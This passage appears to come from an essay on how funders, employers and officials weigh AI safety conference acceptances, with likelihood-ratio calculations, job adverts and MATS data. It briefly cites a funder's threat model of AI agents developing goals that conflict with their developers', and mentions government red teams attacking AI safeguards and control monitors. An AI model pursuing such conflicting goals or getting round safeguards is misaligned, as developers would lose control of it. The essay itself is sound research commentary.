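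The journal also publishes a reviewer's account of each accepted paper, now called a review summary and originally a reviewer abstract. The founders tried the idea at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on alignment, where they offered one reviewer per accepted paper $100 to write the account. The reviews and these accounts together cost about $850 per paper.

One of the ODYSSEY papers, by Aryeh Brill, models how AI systems might acquire general abilities as they grow. Brill's abstract reports that these abilities appear abruptly once a system reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, adds that nothing in Brill's model learns, since it only describes the best way to divide a fixed capacity between specialised and general circuits. Saurous also notes that the paper doesn't explain why the jump happens or which parameter values are realistic. A reader who can't follow the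 algebra can learn from the review why the paper is weak evidence about real AI systems.

ODYSSEY instructed reviewers to describe specific weaknesses and avoid an overall verdict. This gives readers reasons they can assess for themselves, but someone outside the field may not know how much a weakness matters. Authors can withdraw a paper if they can't agree with the editors on the wording, which may lead reviewers to soften their criticism. ODYSSEY's founders expected conflicts over this but saw very few.

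### Objections to a specialist journal

Specialists can spot problems that a general reviewer would miss, but there are few of them, many know each other, and they may share assumptions that an outsider would question. The journal tells reviewers who wrote the paper, because the founders think preprints and AI tools have made anonymity hopeless. It therefore lacks the protection against deference to famous names that double-blind review offers.

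Paying reviewers creates further conflicts of interest. The founders acknowledge that editors might favour friends when they assign paid reviews or judge their quality, and that other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to profit from philanthropic money. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment at all. The journal's money also comes from within the field, mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

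The journal has some safeguards. Editors will normally invite at most one reviewer whom the author suggested, and they plan to recruit from neighbouring disciplines. Members of the advisory board can hear complaints against editors. The senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, which may help the journal's standing outside the field. But the journal is new and has no reputation yet, and authors who publish there can't publish the same work at a conference, so a young researcher who needs a well-known name on a CV may reasonably choose NeurIPS.

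Without such a journal, much conceptual work would get only informal comments. These arrive quickly, but the founders consider them very uneven and say that few posts except the most popular get deep expert review. Some alignment researchers complain that forum discussions repeat the same disagreements about whether a line of work is worth pursuing and seldom examine its details. The post about contrast-consistent search is an exception, because its criticism concerned exactly what the experiment measured. Other researchers give detailed feedback privately, because a review that strangers can understand takes much longer to write. Private feedback may improve the paper, but it isn't available to readers who need help judging the work.

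## Whether funders, hiring committees and policymakers give it too much weight

Funders and employers in AI safety mostly describe conference papers as one kind of evidence among several. The main US rules on scientific evidence treat peer review similarly. How people apply these criteria is much less certain, because no published study seems to have measured how much an acceptance changes any of these groups' decisions.

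### What too much weight would mean

People give too much weight to an acceptance if they treat it as stronger evidence than its likelihood ratio for the property they care about, or if they count it again after reading the paper. In an earlier illustration, acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1.4 for relevance and raised the probability that a paper was relevant from 33% to 42%. A funder who raised it to 60% would be treating the ratio as 3.

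Double counting is easier to miss. An expert who has read a paper and would have noticed everything the conference committee noticed should not become more confident in the paper because it was accepted, since that would count the same evidence twice.

A funder who knows that acceptance is weak evidence can still use it as a quick first filter without giving it too much weight. Suppose a funder receives 800 applications, 200 of them good, and has time to read 100. If 60% of the good applicants and 30% of the others have an accepted paper, then 300 applicants have one, and 120 of those are good. Reading 100 of the 300 should turn up 40 good applications, compared with 25 among 100 picked at random. However, the 80 good applicants without an accepted paper would have no chance.

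An employer may also value acceptances because other people respect them. If universities and officials take published researchers more seriously, an employer can reasonably prefer a published candidate without believing that the candidate's papers are any better. But if every institution values acceptances because the others do, this preference can sustain itself and give acceptances more influence than the evidence justifies, even though nobody is wrong about the evidence.

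Researchers could test for overweighting by giving assessors the same paper or CV and telling a random half of them that a conference had accepted the work. Stelmakh's trial, in which novice reviewers gave papers lower scores after learning of an earlier rejection, came close to this. The reviewers may have been double counting, but the trial doesn't show that they reacted too strongly, because an earlier rejection is some evidence of problems that a novice could overlook. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with funders, employers or officials.

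### What funders say they assess

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with a coalition of companies, charities and public agencies. The project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team is likely to deliver.

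Past papers matter mainly for the criterion that includes the team's track record. Applicants list the five most relevant outputs by themselves and their collaborators, and these can be publications, preprints, patents or products. They can therefore list a preprint that no conference committee has reviewed instead of a NeurIPS paper. But they also link to a profile on a site such as Google Scholar, so assessors can easily see where they have published.

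The project received more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, assessors judged every one against the five criteria, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The main written parts of a first-stage application came to at most 1,200 words, so 800 applications would total under a million words, which a team of assessors could read without first filtering by publications. Expert reviewers then studied the full proposals. Each funder in the coalition could also apply its own criteria, so the published criteria may not explain every decision.

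Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) appears to be the largest philanthropic funder of published safety research. In the July 2026 count of safety papers at the three conferences, 120 credited it in their acknowledgments, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research. It asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest and encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply.

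In its request, the funder is concerned that AI agents close to human ability could develop goals that conflict with those of their developers, and that safety methods which work on such agents could fail on much more capable systems. It warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to these threat models. This would let it assess relevance directly, without inferring it from past acceptances.

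In a call for work on evaluating AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy required new benchmarks to have construct validity and be relevant to global catastrophic risk, among other things. Conference acceptance would be a poor substitute for checking either, since review forms have no separate rating for relevance and many accepted benchmarks come with no evidence of validity.

The team behind the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) has also made grants under the Long-Term Future Fund. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* puts a clear account of how the work would reduce AI risk (a theory of change) first. The fund also favours applicants with a record of valuable work, but accepts other signs of promise from people new to AI safety. One grantmaker writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Others read both and add their own scores, and the fund approves grants whose average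 score exceeds a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

The ARM Fund's team counts its support for Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, among its better grants. Other funders were sceptical at the time about technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. A funder that chose grants by publications would probably have missed the project.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, also looks mainly at the proposed project. Its *Assessment Criteria* include the project's importance to society, the team's ability to carry it out, and whether similar work would soon happen anyway.

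All of this is evidence about stated criteria only. An assessor judging a track record could still give too much weight to a list of NeurIPS papers. An assessor who can't judge an applicant's technical work could also make the opposite mistake and lose information by ignoring acceptances. Finding out which mistake is more common would require the assessors' scores and a later measure of how useful the projects were.

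### Acceptances as reported results

The Alignment Project asks grantees for milestone reports and a final report on their findings, deliverables and outcomes. Its staff then check whether the grantee achieved what both sides agreed. A grantee can succeed without a conference acceptance, unless the agreed milestones include one.

Research organisations often present acceptances as achievements. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, announced 73 papers accepted to ICML 2026, including 11 spotlights, as its strongest showing so far (*Vector researchers advance generative AI, responsible AI, and scientific discovery*, 2026). MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, lists notable work from its summer 2024 programme on its website, including a paper accepted to NeurIPS workshops and contributions to a paper that won a best paper award at ICML.

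Such counts are hard to interpret without the number of submissions. At ICML's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, 73 acceptances would correspond to about 274 submissions, so an institute that submitted 200 papers would have done better than average and one that submitted 400 would have done worse. ICML has also grown so quickly that an institute could set a record without increasing its share of accepted papers. These announcements show that organisations expect the counts to impress people, but not that funders reward high counts.

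### What employers ask for

Job adverts give publications different weight even within one organisation. UK AISI advertised two jobs testing AI safeguards, both closing on 30 September 2026. The *Misuse Red Team* advert lists a record of peer-reviewed publications at top machine learning conferences or journals as one example of what might make a candidate a good fit. In the *Control Red Team* advert, a first-author conference paper is welcome but not required, and it cannot replace the other qualities the team wants.

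A third team at UK AISI wanted evidence of high-quality work in any public form, and its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert gives technical publications and blog posts as examples. The team also wanted scientists who could identify flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". An interviewer would learn much more about that ability by asking the candidate to critique a paper than by counting the candidate's own papers.

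AI companies also vary in the evidence they look for. In its advert for *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, OpenAI accepts publications, open-source projects or important internal work as a track record. In *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their resumes. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining, so many presumably applied without machine learning papers.

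Google DeepMind had a stricter rule for one senior post, a scientist role on the safety of its Gemini models, which required at least one publication in a machine learning conference or journal (DeepMind, 2026). It listed no such minimum for an engineer on its AGI safety and alignment team (DeepMind, 2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work.) The requirements may differ simply because one role was for a scientist and the other for an engineer.

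Requiring one accepted paper would exclude few researchers who are good at writing papers and submit regularly. If each submission has a 37% chance of acceptance, the chance of having no paper accepted after six submissions is 0.63⁶, or about 6%. The rule is much harsher on people whose employers kept their research private, or who published it only online, because their lack of acceptances is weak evidence about their ability.

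The evidence from safety employers therefore consists of stated criteria and one firm requirement, which isn't enough to show that they give acceptances too much weight. University departments have a stronger reason to look at acceptances, since most computer scientists publish their finished work at conferences. But nobody seems to have measured whether their hiring committees give acceptances more weight than the evidence supports.

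### Why several papers say more than one

Employers assess people, whose records usually contain several conference decisions. Much of the luck in individual decisions averages out over a long record, so the record can be good evidence even if each acceptance is weak evidence on its own.

Suppose half of a strong researcher's papers are of the kind committees favour, compared with a fifth of an ordinary researcher's. With the earlier acceptance chances of 65.4% for favoured papers and 8.5% for others, each submission has a 37% chance of acceptance if the researcher is strong and a 20% chance if the researcher is ordinary. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the researcher is strong by about 1.86, and a rejection multiplies them by about 0.79. If the decisions are independent, the effects of several decisions can be multiplied together. The last column of the table starts from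 a one-in-six chance that the researcher is strong.

| Record | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the researcher is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted out of 1 | 1.9 | 27% |
| 4 accepted out of 4 | 12 | 70% |
| 4 accepted out of 10 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 4 accepted out of 20 | 0.26 | 5% |

The last three researchers could all list four accepted papers on a CV. A hiring committee that sees only the four acceptances can't tell which row applies. It could ask candidates how many papers they submitted and how often, but candidates with many rejections have a reason not to answer fully.

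The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. But a researcher's papers often share co-authors, a laboratory and a writing style, so four acceptances may partly reflect the same supervisor's ability. A paper with eight authors also appears on eight CVs, regardless of who had the idea or ran the experiments.

A longer record of acceptances doesn't correct biases that all conference committees share. If committees favour a fashionable topic, 20 acceptances may only show that a researcher works on that topic. An employer who wants to know whether a candidate's work is relevant to a particular danger would learn more by reading two of the papers.

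### What the MATS data show

Very few employers publish data on whether their selection criteria predict good work. MATS is a partial exception. An unsigned analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026), uses applications, mentors' ratings and later publications from several groups of fellows. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers.

For applicants to empirical research projects, research skills made up half of the main score. As a crude correction for relevance, the scoring reduced this part by 40% if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had applied for.

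MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* recommends keeping a separate score for an applicant's publication record and describes it as the most consistent signal across groups. Its detailed results only partly support this. The publication score was the strongest single predictor of whether fellows went on to publish in the two groups that had it, but those groups contained only 21 and 87 fellows, of whom 10 and 13 later published. The analysis also tested its predictions on the same fellows it had used to fit the model, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are.

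Past publishing would predict later publishing even if neither had much to do with the value of the research. Mentors' opinions are a more useful comparison. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used application features to predict mentors' ratings of fellows' skills, research and knowledge of AI safety. Together, the features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three groups, and no feature was a strong predictor in all three.

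Even those percentages are probably too high. The model for the third group seems to have used nine features for 55 fellows. Nine random features would explain about 17% of the variation on average, because a model with that many features for so few people can fit noise.

The results were also likely to be weak because mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted, and applicants with few papers usually got in because something else about them was impressive. A publication record could therefore be informative among all applicants and still predict little among fellows. Selection also weakens the correlation between review scores and citations among accepted papers. It could also explain why a coding test predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings, a result the analysis gives as a reason to drop the test.

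The careers of former MATS fellows suggest that safety organisations don't insist on conference papers. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, about 35 of the 106 respondents analysed reported a paper at a top conference since the programme, and about 101 reported an affiliation with an AI safety organisation. At least 66 therefore had the affiliation without such a paper. That number may be too high, because the accompanying text gives a lower rate of safety employment, and successful alumni were probably more likely to respond. Some of the 66 may also have had conference papers before they joined MATS.

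The same survey shows that credentials still matter to people entering the field. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skills and 30 mentioned a stronger resume.

Evidence from medicine also suggests caution about using early publications to predict careers. In a study of physician-scientist training, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that applicant data, including publications during the PhD, did not predict whether graduates later worked in places favourable to research. But where someone works is a rough measure of success, and medical careers differ greatly from careers in AI safety.

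### How counting papers changes research

Researchers who expect employers to count acceptances may choose projects that produce more of them. In the earlier illustration, a favoured paper had a 96% chance of acceptance within three tries, and any other paper had a 23% chance. A researcher who can write five weak papers in the time one good paper takes would expect about 1.2 acceptances from the weak papers and just under one from the good paper, so counting acceptances would reward the weaker work.

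The incentive also affects the choice of topic. A researcher who needs a paper within a year may prefer a standard benchmark and a familiar method to a conceptual problem that reviewers might not recognise as machine learning. This could be one reason the July 2026 count included so many papers on interpretability and so few on control. The count doesn't show how many people wanted to work on each topic, so it can't establish the cause.

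There is some direct evidence that conference dates influence safety research. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes a research extension that ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. The NeurIPS deadline fell about seven weeks in, and MATS reported that such deadlines shaped scholars' approach and focus. A deadline can help people finish a project, but it also favours questions they can answer before it.

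Employers and training programmes can reduce the pressure to get papers accepted by rewarding things that researchers control. Anthropic wants participants in its fellows programme to produce a public output, such as a paper submission. Fellows can meet that goal even if a conference rejects their paper, although they may still choose a topic with acceptance in mind.

### Courts and governments

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested they consider whether the theory has been peer reviewed and published, whether it can be tested and has been, what its error rate is, whether standards govern the method, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

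The Court described publication as relevant but not decisive, because publication does not necessarily correlate with reliability and sound new ideas may not have been published yet. This is close to treating acceptance as evidence with a modest likelihood ratio, although the Court gave no numbers. Judges may still give peer review more weight than this, especially if they can't follow the technical dispute.

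A US executive order of May 2025 on "gold standard science" also lists unbiased peer review as only one of nine qualities that federal agencies should look for in science. The others include reproducibility, transparency, openness about uncertainty and freedom from conflicts of interest. A conference acceptance would be good evidence that a paper had been peer reviewed, but much weaker evidence of most of the other qualities. Critics of the order objected mainly that it lets political appointees decide which research meets the standard.

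International assessments rely more on expert judgement. More than 100 experts summarised the evidence on general-purpose AI for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An advisory panel included representatives of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. They could decide how far to trust each study, whether or not a conference had accepted it.

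Policy researchers disagree more about how much evidence governments need before they act than about whether evidence matters. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also expect published research to cover familiar, easily measured harms better than new ones. They mainly propose that early regulation should help people find and study risks, for example by making companies document and share more information.

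In the journal *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the conference help researchers establish what they agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. Officials would learn much more from a statement of that agreement than from the acceptance of a single paper, which shows only that a few people thought the paper worth publishing.

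None of these rules and proposals makes peer review the only test of good evidence. They don't show how officials weigh an accepted paper against a preprint in practice, so there is no basis for concluding that policymakers in general give acceptance too much or too little weight.

### Waiting for a committee

An official who ignores unreviewed findings may miss a real danger, while one who trusts them too readily may impose costs for nothing. Which mistake is worse depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is correct, *C* the cost of acting if it is false, and *L* the loss from ignoring it if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

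*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *L*

Suppose a preprint reports that a widely used safeguard fails, and an official who could order an independent test thinks there is a 40% chance that the finding is true. If ignoring a true finding would be five times as bad as running an unnecessary test, the official should order the test whenever the chance that the finding is true is above 17%.

The official should order the test without waiting three to five months for a conference decision, because the test is worth ordering whether the paper is accepted or rejected. In the earlier illustration where committees caught a quarter of serious errors, acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1.33 for correctness and rejection had a ratio of about 0.92. Acceptance would raise the 40% probability of correctness to 47%, and rejection would lower it to 38%.

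If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The committee's decision then changes the right choice only for an official whose initial estimate is between about 43% and 52%. By contrast, a competent specialist who looks for a flaw and finds none could provide a likelihood ratio of 5, enough to raise a 17% chance to 50%. An official considering an expensive or irreversible measure would usually do better to pay for such a check than to wait for a conference's decision.

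A rule that only accepted papers count would also leave large gaps, because it would exclude company reports and forum posts. An official who followed it in July 2026 would have found only nine papers on control at the three conferences since 2019, even though AI companies already use monitors and other control measures.

Trusting every accepted paper is also risky. Most of the image-classifier defences discussed earlier proved weaker than their authors claimed, and a regulator who relied on their acceptance at ICLR would have approved them anyway. Relying on preprints can be worse, since anyone can post one, and a company can choose which of its results to release.

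Governments with technical staff can check some claims themselves. UK AISI's red team attacks the safeguards of leading AI systems and shares its findings with companies and officials. Its Model Transparency team contributes to reviews of companies' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Officials can act on this work without waiting for a conference to accept it.
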